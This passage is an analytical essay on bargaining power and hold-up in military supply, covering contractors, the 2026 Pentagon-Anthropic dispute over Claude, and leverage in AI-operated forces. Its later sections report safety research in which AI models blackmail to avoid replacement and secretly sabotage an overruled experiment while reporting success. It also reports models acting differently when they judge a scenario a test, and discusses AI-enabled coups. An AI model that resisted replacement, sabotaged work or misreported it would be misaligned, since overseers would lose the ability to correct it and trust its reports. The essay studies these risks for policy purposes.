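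The contract order may not have been the only cause. Prigozhin had feuded with the ministry's leaders for months and said he wanted to remove them, not Putin. He may also have misjudged how much support he would get from the regular army. His death two months after the deal that ended the mutiny suggests that, whether or not the Kremlin was responsible, a concession offers little protection once the force that won it has disbanded or dispersed.

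Research on coups points to a similar danger. The political scientist Erica De Bruin collected data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years and studied "counterbalancing," in which a ruler sets up presidential guards, militarized police or other forces outside the military's command. Coups against rulers who do this are less likely to succeed, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état*, which introduces De Bruin's 2020 book on the subject. Plotters usually need other armed units to join them or stand aside, and a separate force may do neither.

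In a 2018 article, however, De Bruin found no clear evidence that rival forces deter officers from attempting coups, and found that attempts become more likely in the year after a ruler creates a new rival force. The book adds that resistance by a rival force can turn a coup into a civil war. A government that builds a second force may therefore become safer only if it survives the first year or so.

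Ghana is an example of this early danger. In the mid-1960s President Kwame Nkrumah expanded a guard regiment outside the army's control, and army officers resented its better treatment. In February 1966 the army and police overthrew him while he was traveling to Asia. The guards at his official residence fought back but lost. The officers had other grievances, including the state of the economy, so the regiment was probably only one cause.

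The same caution applies to De Bruin's figures. Rulers are more likely to create a new force when they already fear a coup, so some of the attempts might have happened anyway. McMahon and Slantchev also describe a more favorable study by Jonathan Powell, which found that institutional safeguards, including parallel forces and domestic surveillance, make coups less likely to occur and less likely to succeed. Both findings can be true if an established rival force discourages plotters while the creation of a new one alarms them.

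Counterbalancing is also an imperfect stand-in for replacement. A presidential guard that can defend a palace may be unable to defend a border, so it may do little to reduce the government's replacement loss. McMahon and Slantchev note that measures against coups can weaken defense, for example by making it harder for commanders to coordinate. But a full substitute threatens the existing army's jobs and budget more directly than a guard regiment does, so the early danger could be greater than in De Bruin's data.

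### Private military contractors

Most governments that hire private military companies have little reason to fear a mutiny. The companies usually work in small units beside a much stronger national army, and many are subject to the courts of the country that hires them. The more common problem is that a government puts up with bad work or misconduct.

*How Blackwater Takes Uncle Sam for a Ride* (Fahn and Hadjer, 2014) describes how heavily the United States relied on contractors. In 2010 three US agencies had more than 260,000 contractor employees in Iraq and Afghanistan, more than the number of American military and civilian personnel there. In 2007 Blackwater guards killed 17 Iraqi civilians. An order by the occupation authorities had given contractors immunity from Iraqi prosecution. Blackwater lost its American contracts in Iraq but won new ones in Afghanistan.

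To explain why governments keep hiring such firms, Fahn and Hadjer model a state that can do a job itself, hire a company or do nothing. More effort raises the chance of success but costs more. The state can see whether the job succeeds but not how much effort the company makes. It cannot fine the company for failure, so it can only reward success, typically with future contracts. The model also assumes that a failure does less political damage when contractors are responsible, because voters care less about contractors' deaths than about soldiers' deaths.

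These assumptions can lead a state to choose the worse provider. Suppose success is worth 100 to the state, a contractor's failure costs it nothing beyond the lost 100, and a failure by its own troops costs an extra 40. Suppose also that a success probability of e costs either provider 80e² in effort, and that the state would pay another 10 to set up its own operation. If the company's setup costs are small, the two options compare as follows:

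| | Own troops | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 88% | 31% |
| Average benefit to the state after costs | 11.3 | 15.6 |

The state hires the contractor even though its own troops would be almost three times as likely to succeed. A larger reward could make the contractor try harder, but the state would then keep less of the gain. The people who live where the contractor operates have no say in this choice, although they may suffer most if the contractor fails.

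In this model the state sets the terms and accepts poor performance by choice, not because the company threatens to leave. Blackwater's later contracts may therefore reflect convenience and political cover as much as dependence. Showing hold-up would require evidence that the government wanted better conduct, could not get it from another firm in time, and gave way for that reason.

Fahn and Hadjer extend the model to repeated contracts and find that a state with weaker troops of its own can get more effort from its contractor. The company works for the prospect of being rehired, which can be more believable when the state has no good alternative. They also warn that competitive bidding can make performance worse, since it leaves less profit with which to reward a company for past good work.

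Hold-up theory predicts that a state with weaker troops will get worse terms from military contractors, but the terms depend on who has the bargaining power. As long as several companies want the work, the state can set the terms, and its need for a contractor reassures the one it picks. If only one company can do the job, that company can use the state's need to set the terms itself. A state that cuts its own forces because contractors serve it well is therefore relying on those companies to keep competing.

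## The Pentagon's replacement of Claude in 2026

In 2026 the Pentagon began replacing Claude, an AI model that its classified systems depended on, after falling out with its maker, Anthropic. The episode gives a rough measure of how long such a switch takes and shows how hard it can be to decide which side is holding up the other.

Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, was the first frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) on the Pentagon's classified networks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits over the dispute, traces the relationship to 2024, when defense and intelligence agencies started using Claude. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement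 with the company worth up to $200 million. Other contractors built Claude into products they sold to the government.

Anthropic's terms let military users analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations with Claude, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and allow any lawful use. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put that wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the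 surveillance that AI makes possible.

### Threats of compulsion and exclusion

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with any government agency or Pentagon partner. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

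The California district court found these threats hard to reconcile, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential. But they are consistent as bargaining moves, because compulsion would take away Anthropic's ability to withhold Claude, and exclusion would raise c, the amount a provider loses if the relationship ends. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

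If L is $222 million, as in the worked example, and the split is equal, a provider whose c is $200 million gets (L − c)/2, or $11 million. If exclusion raises c to $2 billion, the government can demand the equivalent of $889 million from the provider. Lost revenue overstates a company's loss, because the company no longer has to pay for serving those customers, but the threat could still have shifted the bargaining heavily in the government's favor.

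Forcing Anthropic to comply might have been less effective. A government order can override a contract term, but Anthropic also trains Claude to behave in certain ways, and changing that behavior takes skilled work. Officials could not easily tell whether reluctant engineers had done this work well. The Soviet defense ministry had a similar problem with its arms factories.

On February 26, Anthropic refused to remove the limits, despite the potential losses. It told the court that removing them would erode its founding purpose. Like the veto in the earlier example, such a demand is hard to settle with money.

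The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months. He threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during that period. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3, and two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its products removed within 180 days.

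The Pentagon had not entirely given up on a deal. On March 4 Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that the two sides were "very close."

The government later conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports the Justice Department's position that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The threat still had some effect, as more than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it.

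### How long the switch took

Early estimates of how long it would take to replace Claude ranged from about three months to eighteen. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would move by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Work on Maven, an intelligence and targeting system that runs on Palantir's software, had moved months earlier.

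| | Months after the removal order of March 5 |
|---|---|
| Lowest early estimate | about 3 |
| Deadline in the order | 6 |
| About 90% moved, according to Michael | 6.2 |
| Planned completion | 6.9 |
| Highest early estimate | 18 |

The Pentagon therefore missed its 180-day deadline, but by only about a month if the remaining work stayed on schedule. The three-month estimate was too low for the whole job, though it may have been about right for Maven. The eighteen-month estimate looks too high for switching models, but it may be more realistic for getting the same value from the new one.

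An agency can turn off a model quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it within about a week. Neither had to find an equally good substitute first. Trump allowed the Pentagon six months, probably because he expected an immediate cutoff there to do more harm.

Installing another model takes longer because the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each one before approving it for operational use. A company with no clearance might first need to be vetted for as long as Anthropic was, which would use up all the time in the highest estimate. The Pentagon avoided much of this delay by turning to large companies that were ready to supply it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

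Contractors then have to adapt the software around the model, and users have to learn where the new one makes mistakes. Trade associations told the California court that their members needed to re-engineer products containing Claude. Michael's 90 percent measures how much work had moved, but people may not have been doing that work as well as they did with the old model.

One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could accomplish what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed restrictions on GenAI.mil, where users could not build AI agents or connect the model to their email. The comparison shows that access to a good model can bring little benefit until an organization has also built the tools to use it. It does not measure the quality of Claude's replacements on the classified systems, which are separate from GenAI.mil.

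Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. But he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and written the memo that justified excluding it, so he had an interest in describing the switch as a success. The users may also have been comparing the latest ChatGPT with an older Claude. In October 2026, Toh and Mullins doubted that the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

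The government's behavior partly supports those doubts. In April, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity. White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and news reports said the National Security Agency was already using it. The government could evidently replace Claude for many tasks and still want another Anthropic model that was unusually good at a particular task.

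Michael said that relying on a single model would have been a mistake for the Pentagon even without the dispute, because any model can fall behind its rivals. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from. Other companies could supply a model, but none could yet take over Claude's classified work immediately. Having more suppliers already in place might have shortened the switch.

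### Who was holding up whom

The government argued that Anthropic was using the Pentagon's dependence to gain control over military operations. Hegseth accused it of seeking veto power and said technology companies would never hold American troops "hostage." Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He later said that, at a December 4 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

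If that account is right, a private company could have made a decision mid-operation that the government regarded as its own to make. That would be a very valuable residual control right. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage limits, but the power to grant exceptions to those limits could itself matter a great deal in an emergency.

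An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, and Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether the company would let its software keep working. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the exclusion that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

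Anthropic maintained that the Pentagon had accepted the two limits and now wanted to change them. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, and the company offered to keep providing Claude at nominal cost during the transition. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. The company's lawsuit instead challenged the supply chain label, which it regarded as punishment for its public statements and its position in the negotiations.

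This is a weak example of hold-up by a provider, because Anthropic asked mainly to keep existing terms and offered to make it easier for the Pentagon to leave. But the Pentagon still had reason to worry. As Claude spread to more systems, the same two limits would have affected more operations, and replacing it would have become harder each year, as in the earlier example of sole supply. A government that considers a provider's terms unacceptable is therefore better off leaving early, even if the provider has behaved well so far.

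One can also see the government as the side attempting the hold-up. Anthropic had spent 18 months getting its clearance and had made a special version of Claude for national security users. The government then demanded different terms and threatened the company with large losses. Asking for new terms and leaving if the supplier refuses is ordinary bargaining, and would have put only Anthropic's government business at risk. The government went much further by threatening the company's business with other customers and threatening to compel supply. These threats relied mainly on the state's legal powers, so coercion describes them better than hold-up.

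The evidence fits Anthropic's account of the negotiations better than the claim that the company was already holding the Pentagon hostage, but it does not show that the Pentagon was wrong to change suppliers. Even the California court, which ruled against the government on almost every claim, agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own AI vendor.

### The court rulings

Anthropic brought two cases because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The law in the California case allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier when an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. On August 27, 2026, the court ruled that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. It also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first.

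The court found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the Pentagon installed it. Michael had at first warned that the company might switch Claude off during an operation. The government later dropped that argument and said instead that Anthropic might hide harmful changes in a future version. It conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

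The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which in April declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of a court managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

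On September 25 the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law is broader than the one in California and covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its function.

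Katsas reasoned that Anthropic does this when it trains restrictions into Claude. He noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users, and that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority held that Anthropic's motives did not matter and accepted that they might be noble.

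Anthropic argued that it had no remote off switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior in each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use models that stay "trapped in amber." Katsas had raised the same issue at the May hearing. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that he said AI would be totally different three months later.

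This reasoning identifies a real source of leverage, because a supplier that cannot turn off today's model may still influence what the customer can do with the next one. But the reasoning fits the two disputed limits less well, because the California court found that they existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The California ruling also describes one case of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government one. The majority's argument could also apply to Claude's replacements, since every company shapes its models through training.

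Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists manipulation alongside acts such as sabotage, she read the term as covering only intentional subversion and deception. She did not think Congress meant it to cover a contractor that honestly enforces its stated limits. She warned that Anthropic's successor would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label.

If the ruling stands, it will weaken the bargaining position of other AI companies as well as Anthropic's. That could protect the government from hold-up, but it could also discourage companies from building specialized military models, much as fear of dependence deterred German steel firms in the 1930s. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, criticizes the uncertainty that the decision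 creates for contractors.

The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. The Washington judges said they did not disagree with the California court's reading of the narrower law. The California ruling therefore did not end the exclusion under the 2018 law.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. A victory for Anthropic would remove the label but would not require the Pentagon to use Claude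 again.

### Estimating the replacement loss

The case is most useful as evidence about the replacement time, T. The Pentagon needed roughly six to seven months to move most or all of its classified work off Claude, at least partly during a military conflict. It had strong alternatives available and a deadline from the president. A government without such alternatives would probably need longer.

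But the Pentagon could keep using Claude during those months, because an installed copy does not change or expire by itself. The formula assumes instead that the old provider stops work on the day it is dismissed. With the worked example's figures but a replacement time of seven months, L would be 30 + 0.8 × 10 × 7 = $86 million if the old model stopped at once, but only the $30 million switching cost if it kept working at full value.

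The true figure would be in between, because an old model becomes less useful compared with new ones. If its shortfall grew steadily from zero to 30 percent over the seven months, it would average 15 percent, and L would be 30 + 0.15 × 10 × 7 = $40.5 million. A company whose model runs on the customer's systems therefore has much less power to cause sudden harm than a private army that can walk away. If the company ran the model on its own servers and could shut off access, its leverage would be closer to the army's.

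The case provides less evidence about the switching cost, K. The Pentagon had to test and install new models, and contractors had to rework their products. Contractors may later pass some of their expense on to the government through higher prices, so the Pentagon's own spending on the move would understate K.

The case also does not reveal v, the monthly value of protection. Claude supported human forces, so v would be only the value that Claude added to their work. Soldiers and analysts could continue without it, though perhaps more slowly, and could check the new model's answers while they learned to use it. They also supplied part of the stopgap share, s. Even an exact figure for the Pentagon's loss would therefore be a poor estimate of what a government would lose by dismissing an AI system that planned and coordinated the fighting.

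## Who would hold the leverage in an AI-operated force

An AI-operated force, in which AI systems do most of the planning, coordination or fighting, has few soldiers who could stop work to get better terms. But the company that trains and updates the models could still stop the force, as could the officials and technicians who control access to the models, and possibly the AI systems themselves.

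*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) offers a simple way to tell who has this power. It treats ownership of an asset as the right to exclude others from using it. The owner of an insurance company's client list, for example, decides who may see it. An AI-operated force depends on several such assets: the model's weights, which are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves; computers to run the model; updates to keep it useful; and credentials, the passwords and keys that let someone give it commands or change its settings.

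| Holder | What it could withhold | What it might want | Source of its power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Updates, retraining and new models, or all service if it runs the model itself | Money, limits on use, lighter regulation | Weights and the means of training them |
| Officials and technicians | Access, computing power, approval of missions | Pay, promotion, influence over policy | Credentials and data centers |
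| AI systems | Effort, accurate advice, cooperation with a replacement | Continued operation, autonomy, a change of policy | Permissions that people have given them |

### The company that trains the models

A company that runs its AI model itself can stop the force at once. If the model runs on the government's computers, as in the Claude dispute, the company can withhold only future work. An Anthropic executive told the court that the company could not update Claude on Pentagon systems without the government's approval, according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026).

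Control over updates is still valuable, especially in wartime. An enemy that fights a model every day will learn how it reacts, and the model will keep reacting that way until someone retrains it. The company could also retrain it badly or, as the appeals court feared in the Claude case, train new restrictions into it.

A company may also have a better model than the one it sells. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, point out that AI companies use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else can, and expect them to keep a growing number for internal use only. A company could therefore demand new terms for its latest model while fully honoring its contract for the old one.

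The government could buy the model's weights outright, which would protect it from a sudden cutoff. But like the owner of a coal mine with an indispensable manager, it would still need people who know how to retrain the model, and they may all work for the company.

### The people who control access

Sometimes a single employee controls access to a system. In July 2008 Terry Childs, a network administrator for the city of San Francisco, refused to give his superiors the passwords to a network that carried much of the city's data. Police arrested him, and after about a week in jail he gave the passwords to the mayor. The network kept running, but the city could not change it while he withheld them. Childs said his superiors were not competent to have the passwords, and he did not ask for money.

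San Francisco could tolerate a week's delay, and its police did not depend on Childs. A government might have neither advantage if its army can operate only with credentials held by a few people.

The small size of the group also changes its incentives. In the worked example, an equal split gave the provider a concession of $90 million, which would be $4,500 each for 20,000 soldiers but $9 million each for ten technicians. Ten people can agree on a demand and keep it secret far more easily than 20,000 can. But a government can watch ten people closely, and can afford to train and pay substitutes for all of them.

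Governments often divide sensitive powers so that no one can misuse them alone. American crews, for instance, need two officers to launch a nuclear missile. But requiring two people's consent also lets either of them stop the system. Hart and Moore's bargaining rule, the Shapley value, shows how much this matters. It gives each party its average contribution to the deal over every order in which the parties could join. If stopping the force would cost the government $222 million and the people with credentials lose nothing from a stoppage, the concessions are:

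| Who can stop the force | Each person gets ($ million) | Total concession ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 111 | 111 |
| Either of two people | 74 | 148 |
| Two people, but only if both refuse | 37 | 74 |

The total rises by a third if a second person gets a veto, and falls by a third if that person gets a full spare set of credentials instead. A government could combine the two by issuing spare credentials for keeping the force running and requiring joint approval for attacks.

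The middle row also applies when one company controls the weights and another controls the computers. Hart and Moore compare such assets to the hull and galley of a yacht. If different people own the hull and the galley, anyone who needs the yacht has to reach a deal with both owners, so Hart and Moore conclude that assets that are useless apart should have a single owner.

### Whether AI systems could bargain for themselves

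An AI system could hold up a government on its own account only if four conditions hold:

- It has aims that a concession would serve. It need not have feelings. It is enough that it reliably acts to bring something about, such as its own continued operation.
- It can withhold work, either openly or by doing the work badly.
- Enough copies act together that the government cannot simply use the others.
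- The government believes that the refusal will continue unless it makes the concession.

Most of the evidence concerns the first condition. In May 2025 Anthropic described a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 read a fictional company's emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair (quoted in Willison, *Agentic Misalignment*). The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. According to Anthropic, it did so in 84 percent of runs even when the emails said that the new model would share its values.

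In June 2025 Anthropic reported a larger study of 16 models from several companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes a scenario in which a model monitored email at a company called Summit Bridge, where an executive named Kyle Johnson was about to shut it down. In one version, the model's assigned goal was to serve American interests, and the company had changed direction. The researchers deliberately left the model few ways to protect its goal other than blackmail.

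*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest blackmail rate, at 96 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta resorted to blackmail in 80 percent of runs, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Some models did so when they faced only replacement, and others when they faced only a conflict with the company over goals.

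In a sample of written reasoning that Anthropic published, a model concluded that it had to prevent its own decommissioning, because its directive was to serve American interests and it could not do so once decommissioned. A model can therefore resist replacement even if nobody gave it the goal of self-preservation. A military model instructed to defend the country could reach the same conclusion.

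### How training changed the results

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause at Anthropic. The company had trained its earlier models to behave well mostly through ordinary chat, with almost no examples of a model using software tools on its own. The researchers conclude that in this unfamiliar setting, the models fell back on what they had learned from their initial training text, which includes many stories about dangerous AI.

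Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of runs, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 percent. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for resisting reduced it to about 3 percent.

The researchers also trained the model less directly, on conversations in which it advised a person facing an ethical dilemma. This improved its behavior about as much as a set of direct examples 28 times as large, and the improvement carried over better to other tests. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with these methods among others, scored zero.

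So the high rates of 2025 do not describe current Claude models, and training can change a model's tendency to resist replacement. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hardly ever resorted to blackmail after direct training on situations like the test, misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in very different situations. A military that retrained a model after a refusal and then repeated the same test might therefore wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

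Small changes in a model's role can also affect its behavior. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Armed forces tend to give systems their own names and roles, so they would need to test a model with the name and role it will have in service.

### From a simulated office to a military

The blackmail experiments show that some models would harm a person to avoid replacement when a scenario pushed them toward it, but they were not meant to measure how often this happens in practice. A member of Anthropic's alignment team said the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

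The models' leverage also differed from a defense provider's. They threatened to reveal a secret, and any employee who had read the emails could have done the same. None threatened to stop doing work the company could not get elsewhere. A military would normally have other people and systems checking a model's messages, although it would also give the model more dangerous things to withhold.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a case closer to a refusal to work. In one simulation, a project leader overruled a research model's objection to an experiment. The model then secretly changed a file so that the experiment did nothing, and reported success. Several newer models also interfered with the experiment, but nearly all of them told the team. The researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenarios to find them, so these results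 do not show how common such behavior is either. Secret interference is closer to sabotage than to hold-up, because a government cannot make a concession to end a refusal it does not know about.

Lynch and colleagues also mention a real incident in which an AI agent published an article attacking a volunteer who maintains the matplotlib software library. He had rejected the agent's code, and the agent was trying to pressure him into reversing the decision. This was coercion but not hold-up, because he did not depend on the agent.

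None of these experiments tests whether many copies would act together. Copies of one model might all refuse the same order without communicating, because they respond to it in the same way, whereas the seamen at Spithead had to organize before they could strike. Negotiating is harder than refusing, because the copies would have to make the same demand, remember what the government had promised and all return to work once they had the concession.

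A government that has the weights also has an advantage in bargaining, because it can run the model thousands of times in simulated disputes and see what it does. No government can do this with an army. The method works only if the model behaves the same way in a test as in a real dispute. In one version of the 2025 experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model resorted to blackmail in about 55 percent of the runs in which it classified the situation as real, and in about 7 percent of those in which it classified the situation as a test. Simulated disputes might therefore make a model look safer than it is.

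The bargaining formula suggests the danger would be greatest when a government has already decided to replace a model that acts strongly to preserve itself. Such a model has a motive to resist replacement, but it also has a lot to lose if bargaining breaks down, which normally makes it a weaker bargainer. After the government has decided to replace it, the model has nothing more to lose and can hold out for more. The Summit Bridge model was in this position. Governments could reduce the risk by removing a model's permissions before announcing its replacement, much as a company cancels an employee's passwords before dismissing them.

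### What copying changes

Training an experienced fighter pilot takes up to five and a half years. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that human expertise takes years to acquire and cannot be copied directly, while another copy of an AI system requires only computing power. If an enemy destroyed half of a force's AI-operated drones, the government would have to build new aircraft but would not have to train anyone to fly them.

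If a model refuses orders, making more copies of it does not help, because each copy has the same weights and therefore the same tendencies. The government has to test and approve a different model.

According to Hart and Moore's theory of the firm, the main advantage of owning a firm is that the owner can dismiss its workers selectively. A customer who only buys the firm's services can dismiss it only as a whole, losing the good workers and the equipment along with a bad manager. Similarly, a government that owns its army can remove one disobedient officer and keep everyone else. But if a single model runs the whole force, the government can dismiss it only as a whole, even if the government owns the weights, the computers and the weapons.

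Suppose a tenth of a human force is unwilling to serve, and that the cost of replacing people and the protection lost are both proportional to the number of people replaced. For an AI force, suppose that approving another model takes seven months, about as long as the Pentagon needed to move its classified work off Claude.

| What the government dismisses | Replacement time (months) | Replacement loss ($ million) |
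|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a human force | 24 | 22 |
| A whole human force | 24 | 222 |
| An AI force that runs on one model | 7 | 86 |

Replacing the AI force would cost much less than replacing a whole army, but almost four times as much as replacing only the tenth that disobeys. Seven months may also be too short, since a model that plans and fights battles would need far more testing than one that supports human analysts. It is also unclear whether a different company's model would be any more willing.

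The same tendencies do not always produce the same action, though. In the tests above, the same model often blackmailed in some runs but not in others. If one copy refuses an order, an operator can restart it or reword the order, and the next attempt may succeed. That may be enough for an occasional refusal, but it is a poor solution if the model objects to the whole mission or does the work badly without saying so.

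Selective dismissal also influences the workers who remain. Hart and Moore argue that employees act partly in the owner's interest because the owner can later deny them access to the assets they need to work. That threat affects a model only if the model acts to keep itself running, and the same tendency gives it a reason to resist replacement. A model that is indifferent to replacement would be safer in this respect, but threats of dismissal would not affect it, so the government would have to control it through training and technical limits.

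A government with its own retraining staff can change a model's behavior rather than choose only between keeping the model as it is and dismissing it. With soldiers, it can do this only slowly and with their cooperation. The results from Anthropic suggest that retraining can work well, but that the staff would need to test the model in situations very different from those used in training.

### Soldiers as a check on rulers

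So far, the less leverage a force has, the better off the government is, but the people it governs may not be. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways that dependence on soldiers and police restrains a government. If the government treats them or their communities too badly, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole units. Even totalitarian governments have needed people to staff their security forces.

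In August 1991 hard-line Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow. Members of Alpha, an elite KGB unit, declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Refusal is a weaker check on illegal orders when every unit runs on a copy of the same model. Suppose an order needs the cooperation of 20 human units, and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If all 20 units instead run on one model whose copies either all obey or all refuse, with the same 10 percent chance of refusing, the order succeeds 90 percent of the time. Real human units influence one another, so 12 percent is probably too low, but the order would still be less likely to succeed with them than with the single model, as long as they do not all decide alike.

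Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone who wanted to seize power has so far needed many people to help, and that AI could remove this need. A head of state could commission AI systems that are loyal only to the leader. Developers could also build in a secret loyalty to themselves, which the government would not discover until too late. The company or a few of its staff could then use the force to seize power, not just to bargain with the government.

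Kulveit and colleagues compare AI's effect on governments to that of oil wealth. A state that lives on oil revenue depends less on taxpayers and tends to give them less say, and a state with an AI-operated force would similarly depend less on its soldiers. A government might adopt such a force for military rather than political reasons, to avoid the risk of falling behind rivals that no longer rely on human soldiers.

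Soldiers' ability to refuse orders is an unreliable check on governments. Many armies have fired on protesters when ordered to, and the same ability has helped officers carry out hundreds of coups. A government accountable to voters may be right to want a force that cannot bargain with it, but its successors would inherit that force and may be less accountable.

Developers could train military models to refuse clearly illegal orders, such as an order to arrest the legislature. Davidson and colleagues favor requiring such systems to obey the law. Such a refusal differs from hold-up because no one demands anything in return. But the model must still be able to withhold work from the government, and whoever decides what it will refuse gains leverage. In the Claude dispute, a company set the limits, and the Pentagon objected partly for that reason. A legislature could set them instead, but it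 would need its own experts to check that the training had worked and that the model would not refuse lawful orders.

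## Whether interchangeable AI models would limit concessions

A government whose force depends on one AI model could keep another ready to take over. Defense ministries already do this with weapons by qualifying another provider to supply the same capability, a practice called second sourcing. A second model limits concessions only if it keeps working when the first model stops working or the company behind it stops supplying it.

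### The Great Engine War

In the 1970s Pratt & Whitney made the F100 engine for both of the US Air Force's new fighters, the F-15 and the F-16. The F100 was unusually powerful, but after entering service in 1974 it wore out fast and sometimes stalled so badly that the pilot had to shut it down and restart it in flight. This was most dangerous in the F-16, which has only one engine.

Camm's *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, a RAND study, reports that Pratt & Whitney would fix these faults only if the Air Force paid for all the work. The company pointed out that the engine met its specifications and that it had warned of high maintenance costs. *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was* (2025) reports that the Air Force had already had to renegotiate its contract with a single supplier after the Navy pulled out of the joint engine program, and that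 the cost rose by $522 million. Some of that increase probably came from the smaller order rather than from hold-up.

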